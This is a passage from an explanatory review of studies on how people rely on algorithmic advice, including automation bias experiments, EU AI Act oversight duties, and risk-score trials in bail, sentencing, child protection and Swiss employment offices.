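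The civil servants in the third study did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, partly on the basis of an algorithm that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the third study differed from the earlier ones in its type of participant as well as its date. Civil servants may always have been more careful than citizens, or more careful about how they appear in a survey.

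The result among citizens also has two possible explanations, selective adherence and existing prejudice. Suppose that, without a prediction, 30% of people would judge a minority teacher to be weak and 20% would judge a majority teacher to be weak. If a prediction of poor performance adds 20 points in both cases, 50% will appear to follow it for the minority teacher and 40% for the majority teacher. The gap would come entirely from existing prejudice, because the prediction had the same effect for both teachers. Under selective adherence, the prediction has more influence when it fits the stereotype. The minority teacher is worse off either way, but the prediction widens the gap only under selective adherence. Researchers need a comparison group that sees no predictions to establish that this is happening.

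People can also favour advice that fits their professional judgement. *‘Just like I thought’* describes an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these agreed with their intuitions, and explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust. An officer who follows yes-or-no advice only when it confirms a first judgement will make the same decisions as without the system, so the advice can neither cause mistakes nor correct the officer's own.

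### Equal reliance can still be over-reliance

The Dutch experiments compared two sources of advice, so their null results show little about how much participants relied on either. The difference would have been zero whether 70% or 5% of participants had followed the contradicted prediction under both labels. An office where staff accept 70% of an algorithm's doubtful predictions has a serious problem, even if they would accept as many from a colleague.

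A prediction can be right even when other evidence contradicts it. The students in Skitka's flight simulator knew that their gauges were completely accurate, so following an aid that contradicted the gauges was clearly a mistake. But someone who reads a prediction that a teacher will perform poorly and a good reference for the same teacher has to decide which is more informative, and might reasonably choose the prediction.

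The null results don't rule out a modest automation bias either. If the first study split its 605 participants evenly between the labels and about half of them followed the prediction, the margin of error on the difference would be about 8 percentage points. For the 1,345 civil servants it would be about 5. The second study's finding that stereotypes mattered equally for both sources is less certain because it compares two differences. If its 904 participants were split into four equal groups, the margin of error would be about 13 points. The experiments are decent evidence against a large automation bias in this task, but weak evidence that people are no more prone to selective adherence with algorithms than with experts.

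### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

A much larger experiment also compared advice from an algorithm with advice from a person. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Respondents had to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones, the same task as in the later study by Kahn and colleagues, which compared a sample of these respondents with West Point cadets. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it.

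People switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. They switched most often when the adviser was a fully trained human analyst, but when the adviser was still in training, they switched more often for an AI than for a human. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people hold AI and human advisers to different standards, and may see even an unfinished algorithm as better than an inexperienced analyst.

In the nine-country data, as in the Dutch experiments, it seems to make little difference on average whether advice comes from an algorithm or a person. One regression in the nine-country study puts switching 4.5 percentage points higher after AI advice, but it covers all 90,160 rounds, including about 10,000 in which participants received no advice and could not change their answer. These rounds apparently count as "did not switch" and are grouped with the rounds that had human advice. If people had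 switched in exactly 23% of rounds after either kind of advice, this grouping alone would have produced a gap of more than 4 points.

Horowitz and Kahn were more interested in how reliance varies with knowledge of AI. They expected novices to distrust AI, people with a little knowledge to trust it too much, and experts to use it appropriately. This would be a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. They scored each participant's knowledge, familiarity and experience on a single index. The predicted rate of switching after AI advice was 20% at the bottom of the index, rose to 25%, then fell to 16% at the top.

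The rise is better supported than the fall. According to the published coefficients, the curve peaks at an index score of about 0.42, while three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31. The 16% figure appears to be the prediction for a score of 1, but nobody scored above 0.9. At 0.9 the same equation gives about 19%, nearly the same as for people who know nothing about AI.

A high rate of switching doesn't necessarily show automation bias, because the advice was right or wrong at random. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, participants identified only 53% of aircraft correctly, compared with 50% from guessing. Someone who is guessing does no worse on average by following advice that is right half the time, and has good reason to follow an adviser described as extensively trained. A better measure is the share of switches that corrected a mistake instead of creating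 one. Among people who had done poorly in practice, that share rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased. This fits the idea that knowledge of AI helps people use advice well, though people who know more about AI may differ in other ways.

People who were good at the task were more selective about whose advice they followed. Those with a perfect practice score switched in about 24% of rounds after advice from a well-trained human analyst, compared with 20% for a well-tested AI and 16% for an AI still in testing. They switched after the human analyst's advice no less often than people who had done badly in practice.

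### Why West Point cadets made fewer errors

Kahn and colleagues found that in easy rounds where the AI's advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and members of the public 18.2%. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The cadets' estimate is based on at most 20 errors, but its 95% confidence interval (4.4% to 12.1%) doesn't overlap with the public's (15.0% to 21.3%).

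Kahn and colleagues favour training as the explanation, though they say they can't prove it. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and about decisions with serious consequences. The cadets also paid attention to how well tested an adviser was. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when it was fully trained and 4.6% when it was not, while young members of the public made almost no distinction. It was sensible for the cadets to take the description into account, but it couldn't have improved their accuracy here because both kinds of adviser were equally likely to be wrong.

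People who scored higher on the AI background index did not make fewer of these errors once the regression controlled for whether someone was a cadet. Knowledge of AI, as the index measured it, therefore does not explain why the cadets made fewer.

The two groups differ in many ways besides training. The cadets had won places at a selective academy, and 236 of the 529 invited completed the survey, for a small amount of course credit. Men made up 72% of the cadets, compared with 43% of the public sample. The cadets attended one American institution, while the public came from nine countries. The cadets also took the survey in 2025, three years after the public. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft by its wings doesn't depend on the year. That is true, but people's willingness to believe an AI may have changed, because chatbots that make plausible mistakes became common between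 the two surveys.

Skill at the task is probably the strongest alternative to training as an explanation for the gap between cadets and the public. Cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, and the public only 52%. A cadet who can see that the tail is the wrong shape has a reason to reject the advice that someone who is guessing lacks. The gap remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores, but five yes-or-no rounds are a poor measure of skill. Because the public averaged 52%, luck alone would produce roughly three-quarters of the variation in their scores. The adjustment must therefore miss much of the difference in skill.

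A researcher could separate these explanations by giving a randomly chosen half of the cadets the AI course before the test and the other half afterwards. A ministry that wants to learn from West Point needs to know which explanation is right, because one suggests teaching officials about the weaknesses of AI and the other suggests giving them more practice at judging cases unaided. Neither might help with the other error, rejecting correct advice, which the cadets did about as often as the public.

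### The duty to oversee AI in European law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives as amended in July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The provider must also help them stay alert to automation bias, which the article describes as a tendency to trust the output automatically or too much.

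Awareness alone may not achieve much. Skitka's students had heard that their aid could be wrong but still followed most of its false instructions. The clause also doesn't explicitly require anyone to measure whether overseers catch errors, and it doesn't mention the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice. A regulator could still ask for more, because the article requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and people who miss most of its errors are hardly doing that.

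For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 14 also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The law can exempt systems used for policing, migration, border control or asylum where it deems the requirement disproportionate. Skitka's students made no fewer errors in pairs than alone, but the pairs worked together. Separate checks may work better because neither person can leave the checking to the other.

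As of December 2026, these duties don't yet apply, because an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education and law enforcement. The rules for AI in regulated products follow on 2 August 2028. A system that predicts teachers' performance to help a school decide on their contracts would probably fall under the employment rules, so its provider has about a year to find out whether people can oversee it.

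### The objection that people cannot do the job

Legal scholars and computer scientists have questioned whether such rules can work. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidance documents, court decisions and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, as the EU's data protection law does. An agency can avoid such a restriction by having an employee approve whatever the computer produces. Another 14 emphasise that staff have discretion to override the algorithm, and the remaining seven require "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

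Green first objects that all three approaches assume an ability that most of the evidence suggests people lack. People follow bad recommendations and override good ones, and some apply their discretion in racially biased ways. Police in London, for example, believed matches from a live facial recognition system three times as often as the matches were correct. American judges often depart from risk scores, typically in ways that Green considers harmful.

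The more accurate an algorithm is, the harder it is for an official to improve on it by overriding it. Suppose an algorithm is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and an official overrides ten of them at random. On average, eight overrides will change a right answer to a wrong one and two will correct a wrong one, so the number of right answers falls from 80 to 74. To break even, the official must be correct in half the overrides, which means finding the algorithm's errors at two and a half times the rate of chance. If the algorithm is right in 95 cases, the official must find its errors at ten times the rate of chance.

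The second objection is political. If legislators believe that a human check makes an algorithm safe, they may approve one they would otherwise have rejected. When it fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the mistake. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Johannes Walter of the German economic research institute ZEW similarly warns that too many people see oversight as a "panacea".

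Green's evidence supports the claim that oversight often fails, but not that people are generally incapable of it. The cadets rejected more than 90% of wrong AI advice on easy rounds. Green also acknowledges a counterexample. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop (2020)* found that child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. How well people oversee an algorithm seems to depend on whether they have independent information and the skill to use it, and both vary from one office to another.

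### Testing whether oversight works

An agency can test how well its staff judge an algorithm's scores by altering some of the scores in a set of past cases, then counting how often officials accept the bad scores and reject the good ones. It should count both, since an official who rejects every score would catch every altered one. Comparing the results with those of the algorithm alone and of officials working without it would show whether combining them helps. Giving another group the same scores from a human expert would show whether a problem is specific to algorithms, though the Dutch experiments suggest it may not be.

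Such a test needs a fair number of planted errors. If an official catches 12 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 39% to 78%, which is too wide to certify anyone. If the officials in an office together catch 120 of 200, the interval narrows to between 53% and 67%, assuming the cases are independent.

There is also some evidence that oversight can improve. Explaining the errors helped Skitka's students, and a warning helped people correct the apartment-price model. But other remedies, such as telling students they must check, made no significant difference. An agency therefore has to test each remedy on its own staff, preferably with kinds of errors that the training didn't cover.

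Green would accept much of this. His alternative to current policy is "institutional oversight", in which an agency must first justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that the proposed human checks work. The public then reviews both, and the agency can't use the algorithm without approval. Green and supporters of gradual improvement still disagree about what should happen before the evidence exists. His proposal would make the agency wait, while they could let it start and correct problems as they appear. Waiting does harm if unaided officials are making worse decisions in the meantime, but starting early harms the people whose cases officials get wrong while they are learning.

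## Risk scores in American courts and child protection

Dane County, Wisconsin, introduced an algorithm and tested it at the same time. From mid-2017 until the end of 2019, officials at its bail hearings received a risk score in a randomly chosen half of cases. Because the trial covered real decisions, it had a difficulty that laboratory experiments avoid. When a court demands bail, nobody sees how the defendant would have behaved without it.

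### A bail score in half of all hearings

People arrested in Dane County soon appear before a court commissioner, whom most published studies call a judge. The judge can release them on a signature bond, a promise to return to court, or require cash bail, which they must deposit before leaving jail. The score in the trial, the Public Safety Assessment, uses nine factors covering criminal history, the current charge and age. It rates the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new crime from 1 to 6, and flags a raised risk of violent crime. A fixed formula then combines these ratings with local policy to recommend cash bail or a signature bond.

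The score is a weighted sum that a clerk can calculate from court records, so it is closer to traditional statistical analysis than to a black-box model. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* that staff calculated it for every case but gave it to the judge only when the case number ended in an even digit. Prosecutors couldn't see the case numbers in advance, so they couldn't steer cases into one group. Judges always had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and they could ignore the score.

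A 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues compares the recommendations with the judges' decisions in 1,891 cases, about 40% of the full trial.

| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail when the score recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail when the score recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
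| Cash bail overall | 25% | 26% |

Judges' decisions matched the algorithm's recommendation about three-quarters of the time when they saw it and 70% of the time when they didn't (first column). Showing the recommendation therefore raised the match rate by only 5.6 percentage points. Judges imposed cash bail about as often with the recommendation as without it, but on somewhat different people.

The complete data gave similar results. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports modest shifts towards the recommendations. Among defendants with a 5 on the new-crime scale, for example, 45% received signature bonds when the score was available and 58% when it was not. Yet the share of defendants who committed new crimes was 28% with the score and 27% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Violent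 crime, missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness also did not change significantly. With roughly 4,700 cases, the margin of error on the difference in new crime is about 2.5 percentage points, so a large benefit is unlikely.

Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call their best guesses. One is that the score predicted poorly, since people with high and low ratings missed court dates at surprisingly similar rates. Results elsewhere make this plausible. Advancing Pretrial's *PSA Research* describes a validation in Pierce County in which the new-crime score had an "area under the curve" of 0.61. This means that a randomly chosen person who committed a new crime would have a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 61% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing.

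The other explanation is that bail hardly changed behaviour. Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on low cash bail, and that the rest would behave the same way under either decision. If a score changes the decision for 6 people in 100, and bail affects the behaviour of 5% of them, only about 3 people in 1,000 will act differently. A trial of this size could not detect such a small effect. The employment official with one training place was misled by the same gap between risk and benefit.

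Imai and colleagues also found evidence, which they call only suggestive, that the score made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards high-risk men. In the first year's data, 84% of women received signature bonds with the score and 79% without it, compared with 72% and 74% of men. Either difference could easily be due to chance.

### Counting mistakes when some outcomes are missing

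A judge could reduce new crimes by imposing cash bail on everyone, so new crimes alone are an awkward measure of a judge's accuracy. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) therefore count two kinds of mistake. A judge makes a false negative by giving a signature bond to someone who then commits a new crime, and a false positive by imposing cash bail on someone who would not have committed one on a signature bond.

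False negatives are easy to count, but counting false positives requires knowing what people given cash bail would have done if released without it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because the judge's decisions determine which outcomes they can observe. Leaving out the people who got cash bail would bias the comparison, since judges presumably chose them because they seemed riskier.

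The random assignment makes it possible to avoid this problem. The counts below come from the first-year data that Imai and colleagues published, which Ben-Michael and colleagues later updated slightly.

| | Judge without the score (943) | Judge with the score (948) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Signature bond, new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
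| Cash bail, behaviour on a signature bond unknown | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

The second row gives the false negatives, which were 1.1 percentage points lower with the score. The false positives are hidden somewhere in the third row. But chance decided which group each case joined, so the share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond should be the same in both. Call that unknown share $s$. In each group, these people either received a signature bond and appear in the first row, or received cash bail and are false positives:

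$$s = \text{first row} + \text{false positives}$$

Subtracting one group's equation from the other's makes $s$ disappear:

$$FP_{\text{with}} - FP_{\text{without}} = 52.4\% - 53.1\% = -0.7 \text{ points}$$

Nobody can say how many false positives there were in either group, but the score reduced them by an estimated 0.7 points. The total reduction across both kinds of mistake was about 1.7 points, allowing for rounding. The margin of error is about 7 points either way, so these data are consistent with a moderate benefit, no effect or a moderate harm. Ben-Michael and colleagues used more information about each case and also found no significant difference.

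This result assumes that a score in one case does not affect the judge's decision in the next, and that defendants do not learn whether the judge had a score, which might change how they behave. Griffin and colleagues mention that defence lawyers also received the score, so some defendants may have heard about it. That probably made little difference, but because the lawyers had the score, the experiment tested one that everyone in the courtroom could argue about, rather than one that only the judge could see.

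### Could the score have decided alone?

The trial had no group in which cases were decided by the score alone. Ben-Michael and colleagues could still compare the score with the judges, because they knew its recommendation in every case. Judges decided 943 of the cases without the score.

| Judge's decision | Score's recommendation | Cases | Behaviour on a signature bond | Use in the comparison |
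|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | Known | None, since both are right or both are wrong |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 195 | Known | Shows which was right |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 89 | Unknown | Could favour either |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | Unknown | None, since both are right or both are wrong |

Only the 284 disagreements matter, and the outcome is missing in 89 of them. As an invented example, suppose that 125 of the 195 people in the second row committed no new crime and 70 did. The judges were then right in 55 more of these cases than the score was. If all 89 people in the third row would have committed crimes, the judges were right about them too, and their lead grows to 144 cases, or 15% of the total. If none of them would have, the score leads by 34 cases, or about 4%. The true difference lies between these bounds, so we can't tell from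 the data whether the judges or the score made fewer mistakes overall.

The same numbers show, however, that following the score would have led to more needless cash bail than the judges imposed. It would have meant cash bail for 125 people in the second row who committed no crime, while the judges imposed cash bail needlessly on at most 89 people in the third row. The score therefore has at least 36 more false positives, whatever the missing outcomes were.

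Random assignment can narrow the bounds further. When judges saw the score, they gave signature bonds to more of the people for whom it recommended one, so the outcome was unknown for 11% of those people, compared with 15% when judges did not see it. Because the two groups are alike on average, researchers can use data from one to limit what the missing outcomes in the other could be.

The real results followed the same pattern as the illustration. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the score alone would have produced substantially more false positives (needless bail) than the judges, with no significant difference in false negatives (releases that end in a new crime). The judges were clearly preferable if a false positive is at least 1.78 times as harmful as a false negative. Below that ratio the comparison was ambiguous, and the score was not clearly better at any ratio from 0.01 to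 100.

This doesn't mean that the judges were better at predicting crime. The recommendations based on the score called for cash bail in 36% of cases, and the judges imposed it in 25%. A harsher rule will usually produce more false positives even if it ranks people equally well. The county could have made the recommendations more lenient without changing the score. The result is good evidence against following those recommendations automatically, but weaker evidence about whether the judges or the score predicted risk more accurately.

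Ben-Michael and colleagues ran the same comparison with Llama 3, an open-source language model, and found that it too would have imposed more needless bail. The model received only the score's inputs, not the police account that the judges read, and it is far weaker than current models. The more lasting lesson is that researchers can test a new algorithm on data from an old experiment, as long as they can compute what the algorithm would have recommended.

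A limitation for any policy use is that this framework treats cash bail as the right decision for anyone who would commit a crime on a signature bond, even if that person would commit the same crime after paying bail. If bail changes the behavior of only 5% of people, most of the decisions counted as right would not prevent a crime.

### Mistakes and different aims in Virginia

A judge can also depart from a score while agreeing with its prediction. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studied felony sentencing in Virginia, where courts adopted a risk score in 2002. Judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores, but there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

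Age was part of the explanation. Young people reoffend more often, so they tend to have high scores. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* reports that judges systematically showed leniency to young defendants despite this risk. They may have thought that a 19-year-old is less to blame for a crime than a 40-year-old, or has more to lose from years in prison. A judge who reasons this way isn't misreading the score, so a better explanation of it would not change the sentence.

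The judges seem to have been only partly lenient towards young defendants, sentencing them more harshly after the score was introduced, but less harshly than it recommended. According to The Washington Informer, which reported on the 2019 version, defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences grew 12% longer relative to those of older defendants.

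In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) simulated what would have happened if judges had followed the recommendations strictly. Fewer people would have gone to prison, but young people would have received longer sentences. Whether the judges' discretion did harm therefore depends on how one weighs fewer people in prison against longer sentences for the young, which can't be settled by measuring accuracy alone. The study also relies on changes around the time Virginia adopted the score, rather than on random assignment as in Dane County, so other developments in the courts could explain some of its findings.

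An experimenter can distinguish mistaken predictions from different aims by asking participants for a prediction as well as a decision. Suppose a score puts a young defendant's risk at 60% and the judge chooses a short sentence. If the judge also puts the risk at 60%, the disagreement is about the purpose of sentencing, but if the judge puts it at 20%, they disagree about the risk itself. Similarly, policy analysts who don't act on an estimate may doubt it, or they may believe it but care more about a group that would gain less.

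### Do judges' overrides improve on the algorithm?

Judges' mistakes are easier to identify in bail decisions than in sentencing, because the law gives judges fewer legitimate aims. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large mid-Atlantic city where bail judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm recommended detention in about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 54% of those recommendations and 12% of the recommendations to release.

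An override can reflect a stricter or more lenient standard instead of a different prediction. To remove this difference, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For example, if the algorithm recommends releasing 84 of 100 defendants but a cautious judge releases only 70, the judge's 70 are compared with the 70 the algorithm rates as safest. If the judge was only more cautious, both groups will have the same rate of misconduct. If the judge's group has a higher rate, the judge was worse than the algorithm at telling who was risky. The Dane County comparison made no such adjustment, which may be one reason the algorithm looks so much better in Angelova and colleagues' study.

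The selective labels problem returns in this comparison, because some of the 70 people the algorithm would release were in jail. Angelova and colleagues dealt with it by using the near-random assignment of defendants to judges. Some judges released almost everyone with a low score, so their cases show how low-scoring defendants in general behave. The researchers used the pattern across judges, with some extrapolation, to estimate what would happen if every low-scoring defendant went free, and repeated this at many cut-offs. Without the extrapolation, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether one assumes the best or the worst about every detained defendant.

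With the extrapolation, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15% of the usual rate. Nearly 70% of judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm, but the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify most of them.

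Unlike the judges in Virginia, the weaker judges here were probably not, for the most part, pursuing different aims. The results were similar for different kinds of misconduct and within groups defined by age, race, education and the seriousness of the charge. If a judge's poor record came from leniency towards all young defendants, it would disappear when young defendants were compared only with one another. A judge might still care about something the researchers didn't test, such as whether a defendant has children at home, but such concerns would have to be common to explain such a poor record.

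The better judges seem to have made good use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar-looking defendants, so an agency could not find its best judges by counting overrides. Years of experience didn't distinguish the two groups either, though the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

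The setting may have made it hard for judges to add much. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing. Hearings lasted less than five minutes, and judges rarely asked questions. A judge who talks to defendants might have more information that the algorithm lacks.

Judges also have reasons to follow an algorithm that are unrelated to its accuracy. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct barely changed. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of the prediction behind it. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in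 borderline cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision, perhaps because a judge who followed official advice is easier to defend if a released defendant commits a crime. Both these incentives and automation bias would make judges follow recommendations more often, so an increase alone doesn't show that people have stopped checking them.

### Wrong scores at a child-protection hotline

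Child-protection agencies face a similar choice when someone reports a family. A call worker can screen the report in, which sends a social worker to visit, or screen it out. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga and colleagues studied an agency whose software accidentally produced faulty risk scores. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* explains that the software miscalculated inputs about families' earlier contact with child welfare, but call workers could still look up the correct records.

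The researchers later worked out what each score should have been, which gave them an unplanned test of over-reliance. Among families with the same displayed score, workers were more likely to screen in those whose score was too low (for example, a 12 that should have been a 17), so they were not relying on the screen alone. They seem to have chosen well. Among the families they visited whose displayed score was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, social workers opened a case for more than half.

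These workers did much better than the students in Skitka's flight simulator, who also had accurate information available. The workers were trained and didn't have to operate a joystick, and a caller's description of a child gave them a reason to doubt a low score before they looked at any records. But a worker who ignored the score completely would have done just as well on this test. The study is therefore good evidence that call workers used information beyond the score, but weaker evidence that they noticed its errors.

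Visits also became more productive after the agency introduced the tool. Social workers opened a new case after 21% of visits, up from 18%, and linked another 23% to an open case, up from 19%. Visits that led to neither fell from 63% to 56%. The tool may have helped, but the agency could also have changed its standards for opening cases over the same period. Because nobody visits the families that workers screen out, these figures can't show whether the agency missed more children in danger.

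A randomised trial can deal with both problems. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a field experiment in which child-protection workers saw scores for some households but not for others, with nearly identical procedures for both. Because the two groups are compared over the same period, a general change in standards can't explain a difference between them. Researchers can also compare outcomes for all the children in each group, visited or not, so they don't need to know what each visit prevented.

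The trial randomly assigned each household once, at its first report during the trial, and kept it in the same group afterwards. This matters because most reports concern families the agency has seen before. If each report were randomized separately, a family with four reports would have a 94% chance of receiving a score at least once, and the comparison group would soon contain few of the families reported most often. Workers knew about the trial, and the same worker could handle families in both groups. If seeing scores taught workers to judge risk better, they would also judge it better without a score, and the trial would understate the benefit.

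### When people with AI beat the better of the two

An agency cannot learn from the Dane County trial or the hotline study whether to keep the person, the algorithm or both. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro and colleagues looked for a general answer in 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, they found augmentation, meaning that people with AI did better than people alone. They did not find synergy on average, which would require the combination to do better than both people alone and AI alone.

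*AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), a much larger analysis by the same research group, reached the same conclusion. It includes studies of generative AI, which the earlier review mostly did not.

| Comparison | 2024 review | *AutoAnalysis* |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of people or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In the newer analysis, people with AI scored about half a standard deviation above people alone, but about a third of a standard deviation below the better of people alone and AI alone. An agency that tests only whether its staff improve with an algorithm will usually find that they do, even if the algorithm would make better decisions without them.

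Results varied widely between studies. Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations of people and AI tended to show gains when the people were better at the task and losses when the AI was better. Combinations also showed losses on decision-making tasks and did significantly better on content-creation tasks. A person who is better than the AI at a task is probably also better at recognising when its advice is wrong. The bail results mostly fit this pattern. In the mid-Atlantic city, where the algorithm was the better predictor, most judges made its decisions worse, and the few who improved on them were good at predicting misconduct themselves. In Dane County, however, judges made fewer needless demands for bail than the score alone would have produced, but seeing the score did not detectably improve their decisions.

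Part of the measured shortfall may be a statistical artefact. The better of two scores from the same experiment is partly the luckier one, so comparing the combination with it makes the combination look slightly worse than it is. That bias should be small in large experiments and is unlikely to explain a gap of a third of a standard deviation. The newer analysis also provides less evidence than its size suggests, because only 171 of its 1,955 results came with a measurement of the AI working alone. The rest can't show whether the person improved on the AI's decisions or made them worse.

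## Swiss caseworkers given estimates of programme effects

The judges and child-protection workers saw risk scores. In 2005, caseworkers in some Swiss employment offices could instead look up an estimate of how much time in work would follow from each programme available to a client, which is closer to the output of a causal forest. Behncke, Frölich and Lechner (2009) report a randomised trial of the system in *Targeting Labour Market Programmes*. Caseworkers with access to the estimates chose the same programmes as those without, and did not open the estimates for most of their clients.

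### Predicted months in work under every programme

Switzerland expanded its training and job-creation programmes in the 1990s, after unemployment rose to record levels. Evaluations then found that the programmes had moderate or even negative effects on average. Earlier research also suggested that some clients gained much more than others, and that caseworkers chose programmes no better than random assignment would have. The government wanted to find out whether statistical estimates could help caseworkers choose.

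The system, called Statistically Assisted Programme Selection, used the records of 460,442 people who registered as jobseekers between 2001 and 2003. For each current client, it predicted the number of months in stable employment over the next year under each of six to eight options, one of which was "no programme now, but perhaps later". A job counted as stable if it lasted at least three months.

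The rule for choosing is simple. If $Y^r$ is the number of months a client would work after starting option $r$, and $x$ stands for the client's recorded characteristics, the best option is the one with the highest expected outcome:

$$r^*(x) = \arg\max_r E[Y^r \mid X = x]$$

Take an invented client, a 44-year-old warehouse worker whose employer has just closed.

| Option | Predicted months in stable work, at registration | Difference from no programme | Predicted months, three months later |
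|---|---|---|---|
| No programme now | 5.1 | – | 3.9 |
| Job search course | 4.4 | −0.7 | 3.8 |
| Language training | 4.8 | −0.3 | 3.7 |
| Computer training | 6.2 | +1.1 | 4.6 |
| Further training in own occupation | 5.9 | +0.8 | 5.2 |
| Employment programme | 2.9 | −2.2 | 3.5 |

The third column gives conditional average treatment effects relative to waiting. A system that predicts only risk would show the caseworker only the top row. At registration, the rule selects computer training. Three months later, the client's prospects have worsened, and the best option is now further training. The Swiss system recalculated its predictions every two weeks to catch changes like this.

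A difference of 0.3 months between the two kinds of training is probably too small to trust. The system therefore marked in green every option that could plausibly be the best, given the statistical uncertainty, and marked the worst in red. Behncke and colleagues advised caseworkers to choose a green option, with a slight preference for the one with the highest figure. If both kinds of training were green, a caseworker who knew that the warehouse worker was already good with computers could choose further training and still follow the advice. For some clients every option was green because the data were not enough to tell which was best.

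The researchers also randomly varied how much statistical confidence the system required before ruling out an option, but this made no apparent difference to what caseworkers did. The result is discouraging for anyone hoping that a better display of uncertainty will fix how people rely on recommendations, though caseworkers who hadn't opened the display couldn't have responded to it.

### Why the researchers randomised caseworkers

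The trial ran from May or June to December 2005 in 21 offices across five regions. Within each office, the researchers randomly gave about half of the regular caseworkers access to the system, for a total of 146 with access and 137 without. They had excluded caseworkers who said in advance that they didn't want to take part, so the participants were, if anything, more willing than average.

Randomising jobseekers instead would have given each caseworker estimates for some clients and not for others. Behncke and colleagues thought this would annoy caseworkers and lead them to use the system less. As in the child-protection trial, caseworkers might also apply what they learned to clients in the comparison group. Randomising whole offices would also have avoided this, but 21 offices were too few.

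The caseworkers with access had 18,713 clients during the trial, and those without had 16,677. J-PAL's summary of the trial, *Targeting Labor Market Programs to Jobseekers Who Need Them Most in Switzerland*, mistakenly gives these as numbers of caseworkers. The precision of the results depends more on the number of caseworkers (283) than on the number of clients (35,390), because each caseworker tends to make similar decisions for different clients.

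The main results exclude Geneva, where the experiment had several problems. Geneva's two offices specialised in particular occupations and were testing a different profiling tool at the same time. The clients of the two groups of caseworkers there differed by more than chance could explain, apparently because managers had reshuffled caseworkers after the randomisation. Geneva's caseworkers also opened the estimates for fewer than 1% of their clients on average.

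### The match rate with and without the system

The system could help a client only if the caseworker opened the estimates and chose a different programme because of them, and that programme got the client into work sooner. The software logged every time a caseworker viewed the estimates, so the researchers could see which of these steps failed.

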